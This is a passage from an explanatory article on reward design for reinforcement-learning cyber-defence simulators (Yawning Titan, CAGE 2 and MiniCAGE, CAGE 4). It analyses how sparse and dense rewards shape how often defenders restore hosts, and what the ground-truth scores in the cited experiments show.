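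Nobody seems to have justified the ratio. Bates and colleagues call the values arbitrary and found no clear reason for their sizes. Andrew and colleagues explain that isolating and restoring should carry some penalty because a defender could otherwise disconnect every host. They add that shutting down a host can be very expensive because of the services on it. However, they do not justify a penalty of any particular size or state the values they used. In their experiment, an isolated host reconnected automatically after five steps. If a restore interrupts a host for one step and every step offline is equally harmful, that would suggest a ratio of five to one.

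Another environment in the same software, based on an earlier design by Ridley, penalises isolation only twice as much as repair. By default, Dstl's *yawning titan.envs.specific.nsa node def* deducts 10 for isolating a host and 5 for patching it. Patching differs slightly from restoring, but both repair a host without cutting it off. The environment also has an optional penalty at every step for each host that remains isolated. This would fix the problem with long isolations, but it is off by default.

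Andrew and colleagues also raise the total cost of all compromised hosts to the power 1.5, so four compromised hosts count eight times as much as one. Restoring a host is therefore worth more when the attacker holds many others. They say they chose the exponent because it helped a reinforcement learning agent converge in a similar environment. It could also be defended on security grounds, since a firm that can carry on with one infected machine may not be able to with forty.

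Many users of the gym do not deduct points for the defender's actions. In *Entity-based Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Cyber Defence* (Symes Thompson, Mavroudis and colleagues, 2024), the defender's reward is the share of hosts that the attacker does not hold. The Yawning Titan experiments in *Automated Cyber Defense with Generalizable Graph-based Reinforcement Learning Agents* (2025) also deduct nothing for actions, but the defender loses 100 points if every host falls before step 500. Users can easily change the reward, either by choosing one of the four built-in functions listed in Dstl's *Source code for yawning_titan.game_modes.components.rewards* or by writing their own. Two Yawning Titan scores are therefore comparable only if they were calculated with the same reward function.

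### Five rewards on a line of hosts

Bates and colleagues wanted to know how the form of the reward affects the defender, so they made everything else as simple as they could. The network is a line of 2, 5, 10, 20 or 50 hosts, and the attacker always enters at the same end. It attacks in 90% of steps and does nothing in the rest, and every attack succeeds. An episode lasts 100 steps.

The defender can scan the network or restore one host. In a second version it can also place a decoy, an action that the team added to the gym. It cannot isolate anything, so the experiments do not test the charge of 10. They compare five rewards:

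| Reward | Value at each step |
|---|---|
| Sparse positive | +1 if no host is compromised |
| Sparse negative | −1 if every host is compromised |
| Sparse positive-negative | +1 if none is compromised, −1 if all are |
| Dense | −1 for each compromised host |
| Dense with charges | As above, and −0.5 for a restore or −0.25 for a decoy |

The last of these is a simplified stand-in for the rewards that come with popular gyms. It penalises a decoy half as much as a restore because, the team reasoned, a decoy disturbs one service while a restore takes down the whole host. Yawning Titan's own penalties are 8 for adding a deceptive host and 1 for a restore. The two decoy actions differ, since Yawning Titan's version adds a machine to the network, but that alone is unlikely to explain a sixteenfold difference in relative penalties.

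The team also varied who moves first within a step. In one setting the attacker always moves first, as in the standard gym, and in another the defender always does. In the third, which they call random, the order alternates from step to step, and the starting order is chosen at random. The attacker therefore sometimes moves twice before the defender can respond. For every combination, the team trained 25 defenders with PPO and tested each over 1,000 episodes.

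### Compromises that are over before the reward

When the attacker moves first, any intrusion that the defender clears within the same step is left out of both the end-of-step reward and the defender's next observation. On a real network, the intruder might have copied a customer database before being removed.

The ground truth score fills this gap. For each step t, it is

Score(t) = max(m_mid(t), m_end(t)),

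where m_mid is the number of compromised hosts after the first player's move and m_end is the number after the second player's. If the attacker raises the number from two to three and the defender brings it back to two, the score is 3. Lower is better. Because the score does not depend on the reward used in training, it can compare defenders that learned from different rewards.

The two measures can differ widely. When the attacker moved first, defenders trained on the sparse positive reward earned the maximum 100 points, but their average ground truth score was 0.90, which means that the attacker held a host at some point during nine out of ten steps.

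### The scores

The table gives average ground truth scores for defenders that could place decoys. The first column of figures covers all network sizes and orders of play, and the others cover the line of 50 hosts.

| Reward | All settings | 50 hosts, attacker first | 50 hosts, defender first | 50 hosts, random order |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sparse positive | 2.69 | 0.90 | 1.36 | 26.98 |
| Sparse positive-negative | 2.00 | 0.90 | 0.81 | 18.04 |
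| Sparse negative | 10.29 | 22.84 | 24.33 | 33.10 |
| Dense | 6.29 | 12.53 | 8.42 | 32.39 |
| Dense with charges | 6.21 | 10.05 | 6.71 | 31.44 |

The two rewards given for a clean network did best in every column. With the attacker moving first, all 25 defenders trained on each of them reached the best possible score on the 50-host line, and none of the defenders trained on the other three rewards did. DQN, a different learning algorithm, produced much the same overall pattern. Its averages were 1.48 and 1.12 for these two rewards, compared with 3.80 for the dense reward and 5.44 for the dense reward with charges.

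One published figure for the dense reward with charges must be a mistake. The breakdown by network size gives 8.73 compromised hosts on a line network that has only five hosts. For the overall average to be 6.21, that value would have to be about 1.65, which is at least possible.

The random order made most of the PPO defenders perform very poorly on the longest line, including those trained on the sparse positive reward. At least one of the 25 still scored 0.94, so a good policy exists, but PPO usually did not find it. DQN performed far better with the random order, averaging 1.42 across all network sizes with the sparse positive reward.

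### Why the best defender never stops restoring

The action counts show how the defenders obtained these scores. They are averages per 100-step episode over all network sizes, again with decoys available.

| Reward | Restores, attacker first | Decoys, attacker first | Restores, defender first | Decoys, defender first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sparse positive | 100 | 0 | 0.6 | 99.4 |
| Sparse positive-negative | 100 | 0 | 32.7 | 67.3 |
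| Sparse negative | 67.6 | 32.0 | 43.0 | 38.1 |
| Dense | 88.4 | 11.6 | 59.8 | 40.0 |
| Dense with charges | 81.3 | 18.7 | 41.1 | 58.0 |

When the attacker moved first, the most successful defenders restored a host at each of the 100 steps, which is the best policy under the game's rules.

When a step begins with a clean network, the attacker strikes with probability 0.9, always succeeds, and can reach only the entry host. The defender has not yet responded by the middle of the step, so an average of 0.9 hosts are compromised at that point. If the step begins with a host already compromised, at least 1 host is compromised at that point. No policy can therefore average fewer than 0.9 compromised hosts mid-step, and a policy can reach 0.9 only if every step begins clean.

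To keep the network clean, the defender must restore the entry host in the same step as the attack. But it chooses its action from the observation at the end of the previous step, before it knows whether the attacker will strike. That observation always shows a clean network, because the previous restore worked. The defender's best guess is always a 90% chance of an attack on the entry host, so it restores that host at every step. In about ten steps per episode, the attacker does nothing and the defender restores a clean host. A defender that could see the attack before choosing could skip those restores and still score 0.9.

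The argument also applies to the random order when decoys are unavailable. In half the steps, the attacker moves last and leaves 0.9 compromised hosts on average. In the other half, it moves first after moving last in the previous step, so it has had two attempts in a row and holds at least 1.8 hosts on average. The mean of 0.9 and 1.8 is 1.35. Bates and colleagues did not calculate an optimum for this setting, but their best defenders scored 1.34 on the ten-host line, which is consistent with 1.35 given rounding and the slight advantage of starting each episode with no compromised hosts.

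### A charge of 0.5 does not change the best policy

The sparse rewards don't penalise restoring, while the dense reward with action penalties subtracts 0.5 for each restore. Even with this penalty, the best policy when the attacker moves first is to restore at every step. Defenders under this reward, though, restored in about 81 steps instead of 100.

The break-even rule for the three-host firm was that a restore is worthwhile when p·w·A exceeds K. Here p is 0.9, the compromise penalty w is 1, and the full cost K is 0.5. Even in the last step of the episode, when A is 1, a restore avoids an expected loss of 0.9, which is more than K.

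Earlier in the episode, the case for restoring is much stronger. Suppose the defender scans once instead of restoring, which saves 0.5 points. With probability 0.9, the attacker still holds the entry host at the end of the step. If so, the attacker then takes another host in 90% of steps while the defender clears one per step, so the defender catches up only when the attacker does nothing. On average, ten steps end with a compromised host before that happens. The single scan therefore saves 0.5 points but loses an expected 9. Placing a decoy instead would save 0.25, but when the attacker moves first, a decoy does not lower the best possible score. In the setting without decoys, four of the 25 defenders trained with the charge on the 50-host line reached a score of 0.90.

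The defenders that restored in only 81 steps therefore did badly even on the reward they had trained on. On the 50-host line, those trained with charges had an average ground truth score of 10.05. A defender can clear at most one host per step, so at least nine hosts on average were still compromised when the gym computed the reward. These defenders lost more than 900 points per episode, whereas restoring at every step would have lost 50.

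Adding the charges to the dense reward lowered the number of restores from 88 to 81. Defenders replaced those restores with decoys, which carried a lower charge but did little good in this order of play. The charges therefore had some effect on defenders' behaviour but did not change the best policy. An operator who saw only the action counts might conclude from the drop in restores that the defenders were showing restraint.

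The reason PPO learns the best policy so much less often from dense rewards is not fully settled. Bates and colleagues ruled out the simplest explanation, that defenders learn better from bonuses than from penalties. They subtracted 1 from the sparse positive reward, so that the defender received 0 for a clean network and −1 otherwise. On a ten-host line with a fixed order of play, defenders trained on this reward did at least as well as the originals. A dense reward of +1 for each clean host worked about as poorly as the dense penalty. In further tests with larger shifts to the reward, they traced some failures to PPO's limit on the size of each update, which covers both the policy and the estimates of future reward. Large errors in the estimates used up the limit and left little room for improving the policy. Fifty hosts at −1 each produce very large totals, so the same may happen with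 dense rewards, though the team did not test this.

### Neither measure includes downtime

The sparse positive reward depends only on whether the attacker holds a host at the end of the step, and the ground truth score only on how many hosts it holds during the step. A restore in Yawning Titan takes effect within the step and disrupts no one, because the gym has no users. "Optimal" in these experiments therefore means optimal when restoring a host has no downside.

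The three-host firm shows how much depends on this if its hosts form a line, with the order server as the entry host, then the laptop, then the file server. The defender loses 1 point per step for each compromised host, as in the dense reward. There is no action charge, but a restore now carries the downtime costs from the earlier example, 3 points for the order server and 0.5 for the laptop. A defender that restores the order server at every step loses 3 points per step. It could instead let the attacker keep the order server and restore the laptop at every step, which stops the attacker from going further. It would then lose 1.5 points per step, 1 for the compromised order server and 0.5 for restoring the laptop.

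The second policy halves the loss and keeps the shop open, but its ground truth score, the measure that Bates and colleagues use, is more than twice as bad, at 1.9 instead of 0.9. The firm's choice should depend on what an attacker could do from the order server, and a flat penalty of 1 is probably much too low for a machine that handles customers' payments. With a penalty above 2.5, restoring the order server at every step is the better policy again. The ground truth score is not enough to choose between the policies, because it has no term for closing the shop.

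The ground truth score is still the right tool for comparing how well different rewards keep an attacker out, which is what the team built it to do. But the paper's abstract also says that sparse rewards can lead to "sparing use of costly defensive actions", and the Yawning Titan results with the attacker moving first do not support that. In those runs, the defenders trained with the two rewards given for a clean network used the restore action at every step, more often than any other defenders. The support for the claim comes from the CAGE 2 experiments, where the same kind of reward did reduce restores.

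### When the defender moves first

Defenders rarely restore hosts when they move before the attacker. Restoring a host achieves nothing if the network is still clean, whereas a decoy placed before the attack can stop it. Defenders trained on the sparse positive reward placed decoys in 99.4 steps out of 100 and restored a host less than once per episode. On lines of up to 20 hosts, their average score was 0, meaning that the attacker never took a host. On the line of 50 hosts, 23 of the 25 defenders achieved the same result.

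The same reward on the same network thus produces constant restoring or almost none, depending on whether the attacker or the defender acts first in each step of the simulation. In a real network, attackers and defenders don't take turns. When the order alternated, defenders trained with the sparse positive reward used 59 restores and 41 decoys per episode.

Placing decoys constantly is no more realistic than restoring constantly. The defenders kept placing them, which suggests that a decoy protects the network only briefly and that an operator would have to set up a new one at every step. A full episode of decoys would lose 25 points at a penalty of 0.25 each, or 800 points at the gym's own penalty of 8 for a deceptive host.

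Without decoys, a defender trained with the sparse positive reward is at a disadvantage if it moves first. The defender can clear the entry host, but the attacker retakes it before the step ends, so the defender earns its +1 only in the 10% of steps when the attacker does nothing. *Less is more?* (Bates, Hicks and Mavroudis, 2025), an earlier and shorter account of the experiments, identifies this as the only setting in which the reward fails. On the 50-host line, the sparse positive reward's defenders averaged 12.68, compared with 8.30 for the dense reward. The best possible score was again 0.9, and only two of the 25 sparse positive defenders reached it. A sparse reward works well in this gym as long as an ordinary, competent defender can expect to earn it in most steps.

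### A reward that avoids disrupting important hosts

None of the five rewards distinguishes between hosts, although the gym allows a designer to mark some as high-value targets. In *Causally aware reinforcement learning agents for autonomous cyber defence* (*Knowledge-Based Systems*, 2024), Purves, Kyriakopoulos and colleagues used this feature to account for disruption in the reward. They built two reward functions for Yawning Titan, one of which is meant to leave the high-value hosts undisturbed. They also gave their PPO defender a causal model of how actions and network conditions produce the reward, so that the defender could adapt to the attacker's behaviour.

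Purves and colleagues judged their results partly by the number of isolated hosts, so theirs is one of the few Yawning Titan studies to measure a side effect of the defence. With the reward for high-value hosts, their defender had 17% fewer isolated hosts than an ordinary PPO defender and won 40% more games. Compared with a defender that used a neural network to model its environment, it had 18% fewer isolated hosts and won 17% more games. The reduction in isolated hosts therefore did not make the network less secure.

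These percentages compare three kinds of defender, so they reflect the causal model at least as much as the reward. Measuring the effect of the reward alone would require training the same defender with and without the protection for important hosts. The number of isolated hosts is also a rough measure of disruption, because it counts a spare laptop the same as the high-value host that the reward is meant to protect. It also omits restores, so a defender that restored a host at every step and never isolated one would get a perfect score.

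## CAGE 2 retested: simple rewards against the standard one

Bates and colleagues claim that simple rewards lead to sparing use of costly actions. They base this claim on the second half of their 2026 paper, which returns to the factory network of CAGE 2, a harder test than a line of identical machines.

### A faster copy of the gym

The team trained its defenders in MiniCAGE, a lightweight rebuild of CAGE 2 that Emerson and colleagues released alongside their bug fixes. MiniCAGE runs up to about 1,000 times faster than the original when many copies of the network run in parallel. To check that the two versions behave alike, Emerson and colleagues ran three scripted defenders against B-line and Meander in both, with 500 episodes for each pairing. One defender did nothing, one restored hosts in response to alerts, and one placed decoys. The total rewards in the two versions matched closely.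 However, none of these defenders relied on removals, which Cardiff's winning defender used heavily, so the check is weaker for defenders like Cardiff's.

In the new experiments, the attacker was always B-line, which heads straight for the operational server, and every episode lasted 100 steps. For each reward, Bates and colleagues trained 25 defenders with PPO for 2.5 million steps apiece and tested each over 1,000 episodes. They then repeated the comparison with DQN. The four rewards were:

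| Reward | Value at each step |
|---|---|
| Sparse positive | +1 if no host is compromised and the attacker is still in the user subnet |
| Sparse negative | −1 if the attacker disrupts the operational server |
| Sparse positive-negative | Both of the above |
| Standard | The usual CAGE 2 penalties for compromised hosts, restores and disruption |

The condition for the +1 presumably ignores User 0, the attacker's permanent foothold. Only the standard reward includes a penalty for restoring.

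### A small lead in the ground truth score

The table gives the ground truth score, which is the number of hosts compromised during or at the end of a step. Lower scores are better. The "worst 5%" column averages the worst 5% of the PPO test results.

| Reward | PPO | 95% interval | Worst 5% | DQN | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sparse positive | 1.29 | 1.24–1.34 | 3.11 | 1.48 | 1.42–1.55 |
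| Sparse positive-negative | 1.35 | 1.23–1.48 | 2.93 | 1.51 | 1.45–1.58 |
| Standard | 1.41 | 1.31–1.51 | 2.02 | 1.57 | 1.52–1.63 |
| Sparse negative | 2.77 | 2.66–2.87 | 3.64 | 2.75 | 2.67–2.84 |

The sparse positive reward leads the standard one by 0.12 hosts. As Bates and colleagues point out, its whole interval lies below the standard reward's average, but the two intervals overlap. If the two estimates are independent and roughly normal, the gap is about 2.1 standard errors, just enough to pass the usual significance test. DQN gives the same ranking with a similarly narrow lead, which is some support for the result. With PPO, the sparse positive-negative reward's lead over the standard one could easily be due to chance.

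In a lay summary for the conference that published the paper, Bates and colleagues write that the advantage of simple rewards "grows with the size and realism of the environment". The advantage does grow with size in Yawning Titan. But the results seem to conflict with the claim about realism, since MiniCAGE is the more realistic of the two gyms and the advantage there is far smaller.

In MiniCAGE, defenders trained on the sparse positive reward were higher risk than those trained on the standard reward, although the summary describes them as lower risk. In their worst 5% of results, they had 3.11 compromised hosts, compared with 2.02 for the standard reward. Their scores also varied more between training runs, but each run progressed more smoothly.

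### Which hosts the attacker reached

These average scores are close, but the defences are very different. The next table shows how often per episode the attacker disrupted the operational server and gained root access in each part of the network.

| Event, per episode | Sparse positive | Sparse positive-negative | Sparse negative | Standard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Disruption of the operational server | 0.28 | 2.56 | 4.93 | 0.03 |
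| Root access, operational server | 0.33 | 3.94 | 11.55 | 8.12 |
| Root access, enterprise hosts | 1.31 | 2.72 | 2.25 | 21.80 |
| Root access, user hosts | 20.64 | 22.16 | 1.07 | 4.20 |

Defenders trained on the sparse positive reward fought the attacker in the user subnet, where over 90% of its takeovers happened. Those trained on the standard reward repeatedly let it reach the enterprise servers before driving it back. Bates and colleagues consider fighting in the user subnet much closer to what a security team wants, because user hosts have the fewest privileges and matter least to operations.

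The sparse negative reward, which penalises only disruption of the operational server, led to the most disruptions. As with the similar reward in Yawning Titan, the defender gets less feedback as it improves. More surprisingly, adding the same penalty to the sparse positive reward raised the number of disruptions from 0.28 to 2.56, which the paper does not explain.

These figures count events, not how long each one lasted. Under the standard reward, a server that the attacker still controls at the end of a step loses the defender at least 1 point. In an average episode, the standard defenders lost about 99 points, 86 of them for restores, and the attacker took over an enterprise or operational server about 30 times. The remaining 13 points allow for at most about 13 takeovers that lasted to the end of a step, so more than half must have ended within the same step, before the gym computed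 the reward. These brief takeovers were still real intrusions, and an attacker with root access can copy files in a moment.

### Restores in most steps

The abstract's claim of sparing use is stronger than the one in the main text, which is only that sparsely rewarded defenders restore more sparingly than the standard ones. These are the restores per 100-step episode:

| Restores | Sparse positive | Sparse positive-negative | Sparse negative | Standard |
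|---|---|---|---|---|
| User hosts | 62.9 | 62.9 | 6.7 | 16.3 |
| Enterprise hosts | 3.0 | 5.2 | 4.8 | 57.4 |
| Operational server | 0.4 | 7.2 | 17.2 | 11.9 |
| All hosts | 66.3 | 75.2 | 28.6 | 85.6 |

Only the weaker claim holds. The two better sparse rewards reduced restores by 23% and 12% compared with the standard reward, but restoring a host in two steps out of three is not sparing use. All three of the more effective rewards led to frequent restoring, and the only reward with a fairly low restore count, sparse negative, produced the worst defence.

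The location of the restores supports the sparse rewards more strongly than their total number does. Under the sparse positive reward, 95% of restores fell on user hosts, and defenders interrupted servers 3.4 times per episode. Under the standard reward, 81% fell on the enterprise hosts and the operational server, which meant about 69 server interruptions per episode. If interrupting a server does five times as much harm as interrupting a user's machine, the sparse positive defenders caused harm equivalent to 80 user interruptions per episode, compared with 363 for the standard defenders.

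Even so, the restores would have badly disrupted work in the user subnet. The defender can clean four user hosts, and 63 restores spread evenly over them would reset each machine about once every six steps. If the restores were concentrated on the hosts that B-line attacked, some users would hardly have been able to work at all. The sparse positive reward penalises neither restores nor removals, so these defenders had no reason to avoid disrupting users. They did use removal, which is less disruptive, 15 times per episode, but a restore is safer when the attacker may gain root access in the same step.

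### Four criticisms of the standard reward

Bates and colleagues set out four ways in which the standard penalties might bias a defender:

1. Every compromised user host carries the same penalty, although some are easier to break into than others and so matter more in the long run. The same goes for the enterprise hosts.
2. A compromised enterprise host and a compromised operational server both cost 1 point per step, although an attacker on the operational server is much closer to disrupting it.
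3. The ordinary hosts in the operational subnet cost only 0.1, the same as user hosts, although they are fewer steps from the operational server.
4. A restore costs as much as ten steps of a compromised user host. This steers the defender away from cleaning user hosts, even though the attacker has to go through them to reach anything important.

The first three criticisms matter less when the defender is well trained. A reward does not need a separate penalty for closeness to the target, because training takes later penalties into account. A defender that has learned what follows from a compromised operational server will protect it to avoid losing 10 points next. The criticisms matter more if training is poor, or if somebody reads the penalties as estimates of real damage. The third cannot explain these results in any case, because B-line never touches the ordinary operational hosts, according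 to the Turing Institute guide on Ecosyste.ms.

Bates and colleagues cite the restore counts in support of the fourth criticism, and the counts fit it. The standard defenders restored user hosts 16 times per episode, compared with 63 times for defenders trained on the sparse positive reward. However, the standard reward does not penalise removals, so a defender put off by the restore penalty could still remove the attacker from user hosts before it gained root access, as Cardiff's defender did. The retrained defenders did this only 1.1 times per episode, compared with 13.6 times for the sparse positive defenders. The restore penalty cannot explain that difference, which suggests that something went wrong in training.

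### Constant restoring as a training failure

Bates and colleagues also scored all the PPO defenders with the standard reward:

| Reward used in training | Mean score per step | Median score per step |
|---|---|---|
| Sparse positive | −1.37 | −0.97 |
| Sparse positive-negative | −1.01 | −0.96 |
| Sparse negative | −2.25 | −2.04 |
| Standard | −0.99 | −1.09 |

Defenders trained on the standard reward scored barely better on average than those trained on the sparse positive-negative reward, and their median was worse, even though they were scored on the measure they had trained to maximise. This is weaker evidence for simple rewards than it looks, because the scores are much worse than earlier results. A mean of −0.99 per step is −99 per episode, whereas the best challenge entries lost between 11 and 14 points against the same attacker.

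The second-place entry lost 11.4 points per episode on average, so it can have restored hosts at most about 11 times. The best possible policy scores at least as well, so the same limit applies to it. Under the standard reward, the best policy therefore restores a host in at most roughly one step out of nine. The retrained defenders did so in six steps out of seven, which means they had not learned that policy. Without the restore penalties, they would have lost about 13 points, close to the total loss of Cardiff's defender, which made at most 14 restores. Their 86 restores therefore gave them no visible advantage over it.

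This is the reverse of the failure in Yawning Titan, where many defenders restored less often than the best policy does.

Several results suggest that the training settings were to blame. Bates and colleagues did not search for good settings, because the defaults of their software library, Stable-Baselines3, seemed sufficient. Wolk and colleagues did search, using the same algorithm and library, and their single PPO defender scored −17.0 against B-line even though it was also trained against Meander. Its learning rate was about a sixth of the default, and its limit on policy changes was half the default. Training time alone is an unlikely explanation, because one member of Wolk and colleagues' ensemble trained for only 1.6 million steps and still lost only 73 points in total over six tests, one of which was 100 steps against B-line.

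The size of the neural network is not the obstacle either. The PPO defender in *Learning Optimal Defender Strategies for CAGE-2 using a POMDP Model* (Le and Stadler, 2025) had two layers of 64 units, the same size that Bates and colleagues used, and scored −12.8 against B-line. It had the advantage of acting on an estimate of the network's state instead of on the raw alerts. At each step, a particle filter simulates many possible states, keeps those that match the latest alerts, and gives one of them to the defender. Training took 4 million steps. Cardiff's method was still improving after the same number, so longer training might have helped Bates and colleagues' defenders somewhat.

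One possible cause, which nobody has tested, is that the standard defenders learn early in training to keep restoring the servers on the attacker's route and then struggle to improve on that strategy. Against B-line, it loses about 1 point per step, compared with about 7 for acting at random. It is also easy to discover, because all of B-line's routes pass through a single server, Enterprise 2. Doing better means giving up some of those restores, and every failed experiment so close to the operational server risks losing 11 points per step. In Le and Stadler's model of the gym, restoring a host also deletes any decoys on it, so a defender that keeps restoring a server keeps removing the protection that could have made the restores unnecessary. The standard defenders placed 1.9 decoys per episode on enterprise hosts, compared with 5.0 for the sparse positive ones.

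### How far the comparison holds

The challenge entries and the retrained defenders did not play exactly the same game. MiniCAGE includes the bug fixes, but these explain little of the gap, since Cardiff's defender still averaged −16.0 against B-line after retraining with two bugs fixed. That figure is an average over 15 training runs, so the gap is not just the result of comparing hand-picked leaderboard winners with −99, which is an average over 25 runs.

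The available actions may also have differed. Bates and colleagues report the usual 145, but Emerson and colleagues describe MiniCAGE as having one decoy action per host, which automatically installs the strongest decoy. That would leave a little over 50 actions and should make learning easier, so it would not explain the low scores.

The order of play is harder to dismiss as an explanation for the gap between −99 and −14. Bates and colleagues treat the attacker as moving first in CAGE 2, but Le and Stadler found from the code and their own tests that the defender does. The Turing Institute guide describes simultaneous moves with rules for conflicts. In Yawning Titan, the order alone decided whether the best policy restored constantly or hardly ever. If MiniCAGE and the original use different orders, that could account for some of the gap, but probably not most of it, because the scripted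 defenders' scores matched so closely.

A fair test of the rewards would compare defenders that had each learned well. Better training should bring restores under the standard reward down to a dozen or so per episode, because every needless restore lowers the score. It would not necessarily reduce them under the sparse rewards, which score restoring a host the same as protecting it any other way. The ranking on restores could then reverse. The ranking on ground truth scores might also change, but Bates and colleagues did not compute that score for any challenge entry.

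### The critical server or the enterprise hosts

An owner choosing between the defenders as trained has to weigh disruption of the operational server against takeovers of enterprise hosts. With the sparse positive defender, the attacker disrupts the server about nine times as often as with the standard defender (0.28 times per episode against 0.03), but takes over enterprise hosts 1.3 times instead of 21.8.

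Bates and colleagues offer two explanations for the extra disruptions. The sparse defenders may have explored too little in training, which better settings might fix. Or the surest way to protect the operational server may be to sacrifice the enterprise hosts and keep the attacker stuck near its target, a strategy they say "seems untenable for real-world cyber defence". There is good reason to agree, because under the standard reward the attacker gained root access to the operational server eight times per episode, and only a prompt restore prevented a stoppage. A real intruder might act faster than B-line, or prefer to steal data from the enterprise servers on the way.

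An owner who cares most about the operational server could still reasonably choose the standard defender. For a factory, an interrupted production line may be far worse than repeated short intrusions on supporting servers. On the event counts alone, though, the standard defender is better only if one disruption does more harm than 82 enterprise takeovers, which is a demanding condition.

The disruption counts probably understate the harm, though. The sparse positive defenders' mean score is 40 points per episode below their median, and Bates and colleagues attribute their poor average to disruption of the operational server. Each disrupted step lowers the score by 11 points, so explaining the gap would take three or four disrupted steps per episode on average, but these defenders had only 0.28 disruptions per episode. Both figures fit if each disruption lasted about 13 steps, which is plausible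 because the penalty continues until the defender restores the server, and these defenders restored it only 0.4 times per episode. The sparse positive-negative defenders suffered more disruptions but restored the server seven times per episode, and their mean score was much better.

If disruption did fill that many steps, the condition is much easier to meet, because the standard defender is preferable once a disrupted step does more harm than about six enterprise takeovers. Many factory owners would accept that ratio if they ignored the 69 server restores that come with that defender. Twelve of those restores are of the operational server, and each one interrupts the service the owner most wants to protect. A well-trained defender may avoid this trade-off, since the best challenge entries lost a total of 11 to 14 points for restores, compromised servers and disruption combined.

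### Recommendations and limits

Bates and colleagues draw four recommendations from their experiments in both gyms. The first is to use sparse rewards tied to the defender's goal by default, but not rewards given only for bad outcomes, and to remember that adding a constant to a reward can affect learning. The Yawning Titan results support this advice more firmly than the MiniCAGE results do. Designing a sparse reward still requires a judgement about priorities. In MiniCAGE, the designers had to decide that the goal was to keep the attacker in the user subnet.

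Their second recommendation is to evaluate defenders with a ground truth score as well as the reward, and to re-examine published results the same way where possible. The third is to randomise who moves first within each step, because a fixed order builds in an optimistic assumption about the attacker. They randomised the order only in Yawning Titan. The fourth is to report worst-case results and the variation between training runs. In MiniCAGE, for example, the reward with the best average did worse than the standard one in the worst cases.

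None of the four covers reporting how often a defender restores hosts, or which ones. The paper does publish those counts, and without them nobody could have seen that the best-scoring defenders restored hosts in most steps.

The team acknowledges several limits. Real attackers do not take turns, and they adapt, whereas B-line follows a script. The ground truth score requires complete knowledge of the network, which security teams lack, so it can guide training and evaluation in a simulator but not live defence. The team tested two learning algorithms and only a few of the many possible dense rewards, in a project that already took about 1,478 processor-days. They also do not claim that sparse rewards are better everywhere, since a defender in these gyms starts each episode in or near the state that earns the reward.

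## CAGE Challenge 4 and PrimAITE: charging for the work users lose

CAGE Challenge 4 (CAGE 4), which TTCP released in February 2024, penalises interruptions to users' work, whereas CAGE 2 applies a fixed penalty for every restore. Simulated users try to work on every host, and the defenders lose points each time a user's attempt fails. The penalty is the same whether the attacker has damaged a service, a defender is restoring the host, or a defender has blocked the connection the user needed.

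This moves most of the reward into the general formula's downtime cost and nearly eliminates the compromise penalty. The defenders lose points when the attacker disrupts an operational service or when a user connects to a service that the attacker has compromised, but not for each step that the attacker holds a host. They lose no points if the attacker copies files from a server without disturbing anyone, whereas CAGE 2 would deduct 1 point per step. The best possible score is still 0.

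*Evolutionary and Coevolutionary Multi-Agent Design Choices and Dynamics* (Hemberg, Liu and colleagues, 2025) trains attackers as well as defenders in this gym. Under the same rule, attackers earn a reward whenever a user fails to work, even if a defender's action is the cause. An attacker could therefore gain by setting off alarms that provoke needless restores. Real attackers could similarly exploit any defence that takes machines offline on suspicion.

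### Zones, defenders and phases

The scenario is set at a fictional military base that coordinates drone patrols. Its network has eight security zones. Headquarters has three (public access, administration and offices), and two deployed networks, A and B, each have a restricted zone and an operational zone. The eighth zone belongs to a contractor, whose network the base uses to control its drones. The gym randomly assigns each zone 1 to 6 servers and 3 to 10 user hosts. If every number is equally likely, a zone has ten hosts on average, including servers.

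One defender protects all of headquarters, and four others each protect one zone in the deployed networks. Nobody defends the contractor's network, where the attacker starts and always keeps a foothold. From there it tries to spread into the base.

In the official evaluation, an episode lasts 500 steps and passes through three phases. In Phase 1, every mission has the same low priority. Deployed Network A's mission takes priority in Phase 2A, and Deployed Network B's in Phase 2B. Connection rules also change with the phase. During Phase 2A, Operational Zone A should disconnect from every other zone, and Restricted Zone A should connect only to headquarters. Phase 2B applies the same rules to network B. The gym provides the defenders with the allowed connections, but they have to open and close the firewalls themselves.

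### Actions that take several steps

Every action took one step in CAGE 2, but most take longer in CAGE 4, and an agent can't cancel an action once it has started. TTCP published the durations below, and *What a CAGE 4 Score Measures* (Rice, Park and Kwasinski, 2026) reports the same figures for the actions it lists.

| Defender's action | Steps | Attacker's action | Steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Block or allow traffic | 1 | Scan a host's services quickly | 1 |
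| Analyse a host | 2 | Scan a host's services quietly | 3 |
| Install a decoy | 2 | Break into a host | 4 |
| Remove the attacker | 3 | Gain root access | 2 |
| Restore a host | 5 | Disrupt or degrade a service | 2 |

These durations limit constant restoring even before any penalty applies. A defender can complete at most 100 restores in 500 steps. If it restored hosts in rotation, it would reach each host in an average zone once every 50 steps. The headquarters defender, with about 30 hosts, would reach each one every 150 steps. An attacker that has found a vulnerable service needs six steps to break in and gain root access. The policy that won in Yawning Titan, which restored the entry host in every step, has no equivalent here.

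Removal also becomes less attractive. An attacker that goes straight for root access gets it in two steps, one step before a removal could finish. If removal fails against root access, as it does in CAGE 2, a defender that responds to a break-in with a removal will often be too late and then need a five-step restore.

### The published penalties

Each entry in this table gives three penalties in points: one for when a user's local work fails, one for when a user fails to reach a service, and one for when the attacker disrupts a service or a user connects to a compromised one.

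| Zone | Phase 1 | Phase 2A | Phase 2B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Headquarters | 1 / 1 / 3 | 1 / 1 / 3 | 1 / 1 / 3 |
| Contractor | 0 / 5 / 5 | 0 / 0 / 0 | 0 / 0 / 0 |
| Restricted Zone A | 1 / 3 / 1 | 2 / 1 / 3 | 1 / 3 / 3 |
| Operational Zone A | 1 / 1 / 1 | 10 / 0 / 10 | 1 / 1 / 1 |
| Restricted Zone B | 1 / 3 / 1 | 1 / 1 / 1 | 2 / 1 / 3 |
| Operational Zone B | 1 / 1 / 1 | 1 / 1 / 1 | 10 / 0 / 10 |
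| Internet | 0 / 0 / 0 | 0 / 0 / 0 | 0 / 0 / 0 |

None of the three columns covers a defender's action. The defender loses no points for analysing hosts, installing decoys or removing the attacker, though these actions take time.

### What it costs to restore a host

The penalty for a restore depends on how often the user would have tried to work. *EnterpriseGreenAgent*, a page of CAGE Challenge's software documentation, lists three things a user can do in a step: work on its own host, contact a server, or sleep. The software picks one at random. If the three are equally likely, a user tries to work on its own host in a third of steps and contacts a server in another third.

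Suppose a defender restores a host in Operational Zone A during Phase 2A, and its user can do nothing for the five steps. The expected loss is

5 × (⅓ × 10 + ⅓ × 0) = 16.7 points.

In Phase 1 or Phase 2B, the same restore costs

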